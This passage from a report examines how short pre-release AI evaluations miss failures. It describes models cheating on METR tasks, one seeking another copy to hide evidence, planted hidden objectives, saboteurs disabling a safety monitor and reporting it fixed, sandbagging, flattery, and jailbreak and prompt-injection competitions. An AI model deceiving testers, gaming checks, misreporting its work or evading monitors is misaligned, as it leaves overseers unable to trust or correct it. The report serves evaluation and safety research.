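Short access periods also limit long test runs. When the UK institute raised the amount of text that models could process in one of its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the top of the range. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated the danger. Axios reported that testers often share a single connection to the model with others and quickly reach its usage limit. A week of access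 may therefore provide far less than a week of running time.

Simulated time can make up for some of this. Andon Labs tested Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The test was meant to measure ability, but the model also fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and lied to customers about refunds, and did such things more often than earlier models did. Its instructions had told it to do whatever was needed to maximise profit, so it might not behave this way under gentler instructions. Even so, Andon Labs found the behaviour before release because a suitable long test already existed.

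The experiments Apollo needed would have been slower still. Suppose Tern suspects that Alder's agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Tern must build two versions of a task, one with the suspicious details and one without, check that the second looks like ordinary work, and compare the agent's behaviour in both. If the agent misbehaves in 2 per cent of runs with the suspicious details and 5 per cent without them, Tern needs nearly 600 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At an hour per run and ten runs at a time, that takes five days of continuous operation. If the agent's output then describes the second version as artificial too, Tern has to start again.

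### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheating problem

In June 2026, METR had much better access to a new model than Tern would, but it still could not measure what it set out to measure. OpenAI provided GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without guardrails, and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave METR guidance on the software that runs the model as an agent, answered a questionnaire about risk and shared reports of incidents inside the company (METR, 2026).

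METR's main measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. The test set has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs.

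| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

*METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol*

Each way of handling cheating runs has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, since it might also have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three numbers reliable. The problem had grown quickly. A human review of cheating had roughly halved the estimate for GPT-5.4, from about 13 hours to 6, while the highest figure for GPT-5.6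 Sol is at least 24 times the lowest.

Repeating the same tasks for another month would mostly have produced more cheating. A longer window would probably have helped only if METR had used it to build new tasks without the loopholes. Instead, METR used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That judgment may well have been right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it.

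METR thought that limited ability was the stronger protection against catastrophe for now, so it did not focus on whether the model would misbehave. It did learn of misbehaviour, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR found this partly reassuring, since a company that catches and reports crude misconduct would probably also notice worse tendencies. It said it might worry more if a future model looked much better behaved, because the model might have learned to evade detection. METR wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot check for this, since doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

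METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

### Why the windows are short

Charnock and colleagues favour longer access but describe its drawbacks for developers. A longer test can delay a release, and employees have to supervise it. Deeper access raises the risk that trade secrets or ways around the safeguards will leak. The developer may also keep changing the model, so a version given to testers 20 business days before launch differs from the one customers get.

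The last reason is the most serious, because a thorough test of the wrong version could mislead everyone. But testers can start with an early version and repeat the most important checks on the final one if the developer gives them access to both, much as the UK institute did with Opus 4.6. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, controlled access and a dedicated contact person could deal with most of the other problems. None of these measures would remove the commercial cost of a delay.

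Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks outside testers get short windows and limited access because companies give access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, thinks testing just before release is too late anyway, because a capable model could do harm during training or internal tests.

### What developers do with the findings

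A longer test would achieve little if developers ignored the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. From 1,120 findings, its researchers picked out 211 that described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one led to binding action.

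The study counted a response only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would count as having done nothing, so the true rate of inaction is probably below 86 per cent. The reports also include academic work outside the formal testing of new models. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often developers ignore a warning from testers in the last week before launch.

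At least one finding from a short test led to a documented change. The UK institute told Anthropic that Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with legitimate AI safety research. Anthropic's staff had not reported this as an obstacle in their daily work, but the company reproduced the refusals and set out to reduce them. With Opus 4.6, the refusal rate fell from around 60 per cent to 14 per cent on Anthropic's own test, and from about 60 per cent to 26 per cent on the institute's tasks. The refusals inconvenienced researchers but did not endanger the public, and the problem was easy to fix once noticed.

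## Audits of models with a planted flaw

Researchers can measure what an audit misses by training a flaw into a model and asking auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it. They can also vary what the auditors can see and compare the results. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind, an "auditing game" run by Anthropic's researchers.

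### How Anthropic hid the objective

Companies often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The first model learns to give answers that score well, even when the scores are wrong. Anthropic planted a flaw based on this weakness by training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not users wanted it.

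Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that found 52 biases common to all reward models. One was a liking for recipes that include chocolate. Another was an aversion to telling users to see a doctor, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases without revealing why. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that the model also began to exploit the five biases left out of this second stage. It had apparently learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

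Concealment was part of the aim of getting high scores, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

### What the four teams found

Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, while the fourth had only the interface that outside developers use, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

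Two of the three teams with deeper access could also use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. Both quickly found features related to reward-model bias and worked out the objective from those. The third team used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. The team wrote an opening that looked like private notes about what the model should remember not to mention, and the model's continuation revealed the objective. The fourth team did not find the objective, despite what VentureBeat called extensive efforts.

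Three teams working to a short deadline found an objective that Anthropic had trained a model to hide. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, loosely described such audits as taking a team "a few days", about as long as the UK institute had with Claude Opus 4.6.

The fourth team's difficulty probably came from its limited access to the model and had little to do with time. Anthropic had trained the model to conceal its planted flaw when replying as an assistant, but not when writing other kinds of text. If researchers made it write the user's next message instead, Marks said, the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". This happened in 1.2 per cent of samples. When the model had to continue a third-person description of the assistant's odd behaviour, 11.4 per cent of samples revealed something about reward-model bias. At those rates, 250 samples of the first kind or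 25 of the second give a 95 per cent chance of at least one leak, and a script can collect that many in an afternoon. But both methods require text outside the normal chat format, which public interfaces usually don't accept, and another week of ordinary chat would have been a poor substitute for them.

Anthropic's model also had a weakness that a more careful deceiver might not have. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained it to resist questioning. Both methods then produced almost no leaks.

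The game shows that a short audit can succeed, but it is weaker evidence that access determined which teams did. The teams had different members, and only one had to rely on the public interface. If access had been irrelevant and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only public access. The comparison also assumes that all four teams worked for about the same time.

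### Repeating the audit with agents

An AI agent can start each audit afresh, so researchers can repeat the audit and measure how often the agent succeeds. They cannot do this with people, who know the answer after the first audit. In 2025, Anthropic gave its model with a planted objective to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. It often fixed on an early theory and stopped considering others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another program combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

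Pooling short audits therefore helped a great deal, though less than one might expect. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would produce at least one success 75 per cent of the time. If Anthropic pooled ten or more, either the agents shared blind spots or the program that combined their results missed some right answers. Success rates may also be lower on other models, because Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game.

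In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic returned to the model with the planted objective, using a new tool called the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a model describes a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and people can then read them. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. Without access to the planted model's training data, the auditor found the objective 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it.

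| Auditor | Access | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Two human teams | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Both |
| One human team | Weights, training data | Yes |
| One human team | Public interface | No |
| Single agent, 2025 | Chat, training data, internal activity | 13% of attempts |
| Many agents pooled, 2025 | Same | 42% of attempts |
| Single agent, 2026 | Chat, new tool, no training data | 12–15% of attempts |
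| Single agent, 2026 | Chat, older tools, no training data | Under 3% of attempts |

*Audits of Anthropic's planted model. The 2025 and 2026 agents used different models and software, so their rates are not directly comparable.*

The last two rows are better evidence about access than the human teams' results, because only the tools changed while the auditor and the target stayed the same. Each run continued until the agent submitted its report, so the weaker agents did not fail for lack of time. Even with the new tool, at least 85 per cent of the audits failed.

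More access did not always help. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the fake Oxford documents, did better than agents that could search data from all stages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the agents with full access assumed that the flaw came from the later stages and spent most of their searches there. The agents limited to first-stage data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once.

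That also makes the human teams' success look less impressive. Anthropic had trained the teams' sparse autoencoders on the incriminating documents, and in the 2025 tests agents failed when they used an autoencoder trained without those documents. The autoencoders may have worked partly by letting the teams search the training data indirectly. An auditor of a commercial model may have no such documents to find, because nobody writes down a flaw that arises by accident.

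### Fifty-six models and fourteen flaws

A single planted flaw might be unusually easy or hard to find, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. The team used two methods to train in each behaviour and two others to train the models to deny it. Combining these gave 56 models.

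The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it wrote about 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. In that tool, a helper model writes many varied passages and the target continues them as plain text, outside the chat format.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that auditors need to see inside a model. The three best tools used only inputs and outputs, while tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. One of these, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent because models produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. The freedom to send unusual inputs helped most. Tern would not have had that freedom, because it was restricted to Alder's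 customer interface. Developers could give it to outsiders without sharing the weights.

The agent also needed help using the methods it was given. Without the helper model, the same plain-text method did no better than chat, and the agent never tried it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A more capable auditor might make better use of both this method and the internal tools, so the ranking may change.

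The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had planted the flaw as on which tools it used. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The easiest group had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of the two kinds of concealment training. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditing method that works fairly well on one kind of planted flaw can therefore work poorly on another, and nobody knows which kind a naturally occurring flaw would resemble.

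### An audit that took two hours

In these games the auditors knew that the model had a flaw, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether auditors could do this by mixing three saboteurs with two harmless models, all versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team had trained the saboteurs to damage Anthropic's own work but had not trained them to hide this from auditors. When one saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed.

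Anthropic's automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, with the same settings as in a real pre-release audit. Samuel Bowman, who reviews such results before Anthropic's releases, then had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all of them correctly, and for each saboteur he put the chance that it was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent.

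Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one of the three models. It had found sabotage by the other two and nearly always recorded it in its notes on individual conversations. But it lost this evidence when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Running more conversations might not have helped, because the auditor failed when combining results it already had. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

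Two hours was enough because the auditing program had already run and ranked its results. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch. One wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The experiment is good evidence that a short audit can catch a serious flaw that a model makes little effort to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues claim no more than that.

### An audit that ran out of time

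The UK AI Security Institute ran a much harder game with a stated time limit, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two of the five models sandbagged by imitating a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the team that built them gave two of them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, to provoke false alarms.

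The team of three or four auditors first had 160 person-hours, about a working week each. They had access to the models' weights and internal activity but could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit for release, although it was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question made the sandbaggers show their full ability, so a sudden jump in score suggested sandbagging. This exposed Cedar and cleared one of the honest models. However, the auditors became less suspicious of Oak, the sandbagger they had caught in the first round. In the end they classified two of the five models correctly, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from guessing.

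Here the deadline did cause misses. The auditors had the method, the access and the suspicion they needed, but they had no time to try the training method on one of the honest models, or on the hacking test where Oak was hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues later concluded that these checks would probably have corrected both errors and raised the score to four out of five. They already knew the answers by then, so this conclusion may be optimistic.

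Access was also a limit, since the method that worked was forbidden in the first round. The second round added both time and access, so its result can't show how much each contributed. None of these games gave matched teams the same access but different deadlines. They still show that a few days, or even two hours, can be enough with the right tools, and that a month with the wrong kind of access may achieve little.

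### Planted flaws and real ones

It isn't clear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make their planted flaws easier to detect than flaws that emerge gradually throughout training. The UK sandbaggers may be harder to detect than natural ones because they were trained to defeat the auditors' methods, whereas a model that began sandbagging without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning.

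Scoring also makes some of the auditors look more useful than they are. An AuditBench agent gets credit if one of its ten guesses is right, but a developer who receives ten theories about a model still has to find out which is true. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, a different agent, built to search broadly for problems, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it did so by producing a large number of suspicious conversations for a person to review.

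In AuditBench, chat alone reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary replies, but it rarely exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for reading the model's internal activity helped. Making it write the user's messages revealed the flaw in 29 of 32 runs on two versions, because the users it invented kept saying they worked at Anthropic. These results support the claim that bounded assessments more often miss failures that need special conditions, but not the claim that the missed failures are more serious, because the researchers did not choose the hidden behaviours to be more serious than the obvious ones.

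The longest processes that AuditBench tested were conversations of several turns. One model had a planted tendency to defer to users even when they were wrong. The agent identified this in 17 of 64 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 41 of 64 when it could also read summaries of longer conversations that another program had conducted. Another model grew steadily more excitable over a few turns of conversation. The summaries described this change plainly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

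A flaw that develops over weeks, or between two companies' agents, is less like the flaws planted in these games, which all sat inside one model and which auditors could trigger within a single session. To test Tern's problem, researchers would have to plant something like the rule about invoices in an agent's accumulated notes, or split a flaw between Alder's two agents so that neither misbehaved alone. They would then have to give some auditors two weeks and others two months, with the same access.

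## Fixed attack tests against open attack competitions

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what auditors should find. Nobody has a full list of a model's natural flaws, but researchers can attack the same system in two ways and compare the results. In a fixed test, they send a list of known attacks and count how many succeed. An adaptive attacker, either a person or a program, studies each reply, changes the attack and tries again. The difference between the two results is a minimum for what the fixed test missed among failures that an attacker can provoke.

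### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, made this comparison for 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids. Others were meant to stop prompt injections, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Most of the designers had reported that attackers almost never succeeded. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

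Two of the defences change the prompt to remind the model what the user asked for. On a standard benchmark, fixed attacks got past them as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an automated search got past both more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time and the automated search 96 per cent. Even the most resistant of four filters that screen for malicious text failed 71 per cent of the time.

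The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and its more than 500 entrants beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of these, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The comparison is unfair to the software because it sets hundreds of people against one program.

Adaptive attackers also get more tries, which accounts for some of the gap. One of the automated methods ran 32 sessions of five rounds against each target, or 160 attempts. If a tester had 160 different fixed attacks, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of working, at least one would work 80 per cent of the time. This part of the gap comes from sampling error in the original tests, which a longer list of attacks would have reduced.

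But the record of one attack suggests there was coverage error too. The program's early attempts against a defence called Data Sentinel all failed. Partway through, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that succeeded. A thousand more attempts like the early ones would probably have failed as well.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so they assumed an attacker with ample computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the defence. A casual attacker would do worse, and Nasr and colleagues think filters remain useful against unsophisticated attacks.

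### Three competitions against agents

Larger contests have tested the models themselves. For a month from 8 March 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 22 models working as agents with simulated tools. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the contest. In each of 44 scenarios, attackers tried to make the agent break a rule, such as a ban on disclosing another patient's medical records. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 violations. Attackers succeeded against every model on every type of behaviour they were asked to provoke.

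Attackers succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions when they talked to the agent directly and 27.1 per cent when they planted instructions in data that it would read. An assessor with access only to the chat window would have missed the more successful route, however long the assessment lasted.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* states that nearly all agents break their rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries. Those queries were replays rather than new attempts. The organisers ran 4,700 of the competition's best attacks against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. In the competition itself, about one attempt in 29 succeeded.

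*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports a competition with a harder task. Attackers could only plant text in something the agent would read. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the organisers checked both that the agent had taken a harmful action and that its final reply hid this from the user. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

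Gray Swan has repeated this contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection. In October the company relaunched its competition platform with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, contains the newest results, from a contest held from 16 to 27 November.

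| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 | 3.4% | not comparable |
| Concealed injections, published March 2026 | 464 | 272,000 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 0.5–8.5% |
| November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% | 0.3–11.4% |

*Results of three open attack competitions. The 2025 organisers ranked models by session and not by attempt.*

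The attackers' overall success rate has barely changed in 20 months, but models may still have improved. Each contest used new scenarios and newer models, and many attackers had more practice.

None of these contests lasted much longer than an ordinary assessment, and the November one took only twelve days. Their advantage was that they had many participants, who could choose their own methods. The number of participants matters because skill varies so much. In November, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke anything. If Tern's six testers had been drawn at random from that group, there would be a one in six chance that none of them found a failure. Professionals should do better, but a client can't easily tell how much better.

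### Whether the findings level off

Dziemian and colleagues plotted successes against attempts for each of their 13 models, and the lines were nearly straight. If attackers had been running out of things to find, the lines would have risen steeply and then flattened. At the end of the contest, another thousand attempts on a model produced about as many successes as a thousand had in the first week or so. A time limit at any point would therefore have cut off further findings.

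Stopping a test early matters most for robust models, because small tests tend to miss rare failures. If 8.5 per cent of attacks succeed, a hundred independent attempts would almost certainly break the model at least once, but if only 0.5 per cent succeed, the chance falls to 39 per cent.

For several models, the lines steepened between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an approach that worked widely and reused it. A team that stopped at 3,000 attempts would have underestimated how vulnerable those models were to attack.

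The organisers removed exact duplicates but counted a reworded attack as a new success, so the number of successes can keep rising in a straight line after attackers have stopped finding new weaknesses. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A count of the scenarios in which each model failed at least once is less affected by this problem and separates the models more clearly. Attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13, and 12,000 attempts failed to break it in the other 24.

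Counting attempts is also a poor substitute for counting hours, because one attack may take a minute to write and another a day. Anthropic estimated the hours when it tested its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block questions and answers about weapons. It offered a bounty for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours and nobody succeeded, though this prototype also refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more usable version, which blocked all but 4.4 per cent of 10,000 computer-generated attacks, and invited the public to attack it in February 2025. After five days, someone had passed all eight levels of the challenge. By the end, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours, four had passed every level, and one had found a universal jailbreak.

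Unlike the curve for agents, this one stays almost flat for thousands of hours, and then a few people get through. At one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, Tern's six testers, working ten eight-hour days each, would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding one. The estimate is very rough, since it depends on a single success and assumes that Tern's staff are no better than the average entrant. It does suggest that a two-week test of a strong defence will probably end before anyone finds a universal jailbreak.

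Testers who keep trying have usually found a way past a model's safeguards. Xander Davies, whose team at the UK institute has tested safeguards for most of the leading developers, said the team had found jailbreaks for every frontier model, though better safeguards had made the work much harder (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). If some attack always exists, a verdict of "broken" or "not broken" mostly reflects how long the testers kept going, and the effort they needed to find an attack is more informative.

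*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of reliably getting each of four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The dollar figure shows where the search stopped, which a pass alone would not, but it reflects only one team's methods, and a cleverer attacker might pay far less.

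Fable 5 had already faced a tougher test in its public release. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access because of a jailbreak related to cybersecurity, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The model returned on 1 July with the problem addressed, four weeks before FAR.AI published its ranking. The quick discovery suggests that testing before the launch had missed something serious. It is harder to tell whether a longer test would have caught it, because a release adds a huge number of new users as well as extra time.

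### Weaknesses outside the model

All of these contests tested a model, either alone or with simulated tools. Microsoft's red team has tested more than 100 finished products, and it published eight lessons from that work in January 2025. It advises testers to start with what the whole system can do and where people will use it. In one application that processed video, the team found an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The component was separate from the language model, so prompting the model alone would not have revealed it.

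Microsoft's team also treats red teaming and benchmarking as separate jobs. Benchmarks compare models on already defined harms, while red teams look for harms that are new or depend on the setting. The team's case studies show that serious flaws occur in the surrounding software, but because they are only illustrations, they can't show what share of all flaws these make up. An open competition with simulated tools would have missed the video flaw, as would a fixed test. Gray Swan has since moved closer to real products by running a three-week bounty on production agents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls this bounty the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

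### What fixed tests do better

Competitions exaggerate the danger in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues showed attackers the whole preceding conversation and told them exactly which action the agent had to take, which a real attacker would have to find out. They describe their results as an upper limit for attacks of that type and warn against using the percentages to measure security in real products. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes, and some attacks failed when the organisers ran them again on the same model.

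Prizes also affect which failures people look for. Gray Swan's 2025 contest rewarded the number of violations, speed and being first, while Nasr's contest paid extra for the shortest successful attack. Neither offered money for failures that take weeks to develop. The contest that Dziemian's team ran gave the attacker one chance to plant text and the agent one turn to respond, so attacks that escalate over several exchanges were out of scope. These competitions are strong evidence that fixed lists miss attacks that people find when they can adapt, but weak evidence about slow-developing and cross-system failures, because their organisers also limited the scope.

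A fixed test is much better for comparing models. For example, one of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat, such as by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every model faces the same 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

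| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*Selected results from Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, December 2026*

No open competition could produce this table, because entrants would have spent different amounts of effort on each model. The test also needs no attacker, so it shows what agents do when nobody is trying to corrupt them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5 did. Smaller differences are less reliable. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the benchmark easily separates it from Grok 4.7 but only just from the best Gemini 4 model.

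A low score describes an agent's behavior in only those 25 scenarios. An agent that never cheats in them might do so in a longer task or alongside other agents. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which should help the test stay useful for longer. According to Faisal, the company funds the public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but developers also pay it for private evaluations.

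Both kinds of test can mislead people who don't check what the percentage measures. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in the November competition, where 11.4 per cent of attempts against it succeeded. On the tracker's benchmark for prompt injection, attackers given 15 attempts broke it 94.3 per cent of the time, according to Faisal. The two tests used different attacks, but the number of attempts could explain most of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 11.4 per cent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 84 per cent of the time.

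Fixed tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reported that the company's latest models scored too well on commonly used robustness tests for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI responded by training a model as an automated attacker. This approach may eventually be as persistent as a human campaign, at a cost low enough for developers to repeat it for every release.

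Gray Swan refreshes its fixed tests with attacks that worked in its competitions, which it replays on later models. The results depend heavily on which model the attacks first broke. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model in their contest, the 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the others. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5. A developer that tested its most robust model with attacks collected from weaker ones would see almost none of them work and would learn very little. It needs attacks that have already broken a model about as strong as its own, and somebody has to run a new campaign to find them.

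## The GPT-4o update and harms that build over long use

Attack competitions find failures that somebody is trying to cause, but an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, caused problems for ordinary users without an attacker. OpenAI released the update in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when this was dishonest or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

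OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was live for less than a week, but in a product that had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

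### What OpenAI checked before the release

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of learning from user feedback and using memory. One change rewarded the model for the kinds of answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This case fits Brundage and colleagues' warning that a system built from safe parts may still be unsafe, except that OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it.

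| Check | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics like suicide and health | None reported |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test (a trial on a small share of users) | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

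*OpenAI's checks on the April 2025 update*

None of these checks scored sycophancy. The hands-on testers did not have it on their list, and some of them were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The company usually reserves red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so an update it expected to be "fairly subtle" may not have been red teamed.

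OpenAI then overruled a vague warning from a few expert testers and released the update because trial users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The assessment was therefore only partly to blame.

### A missing question

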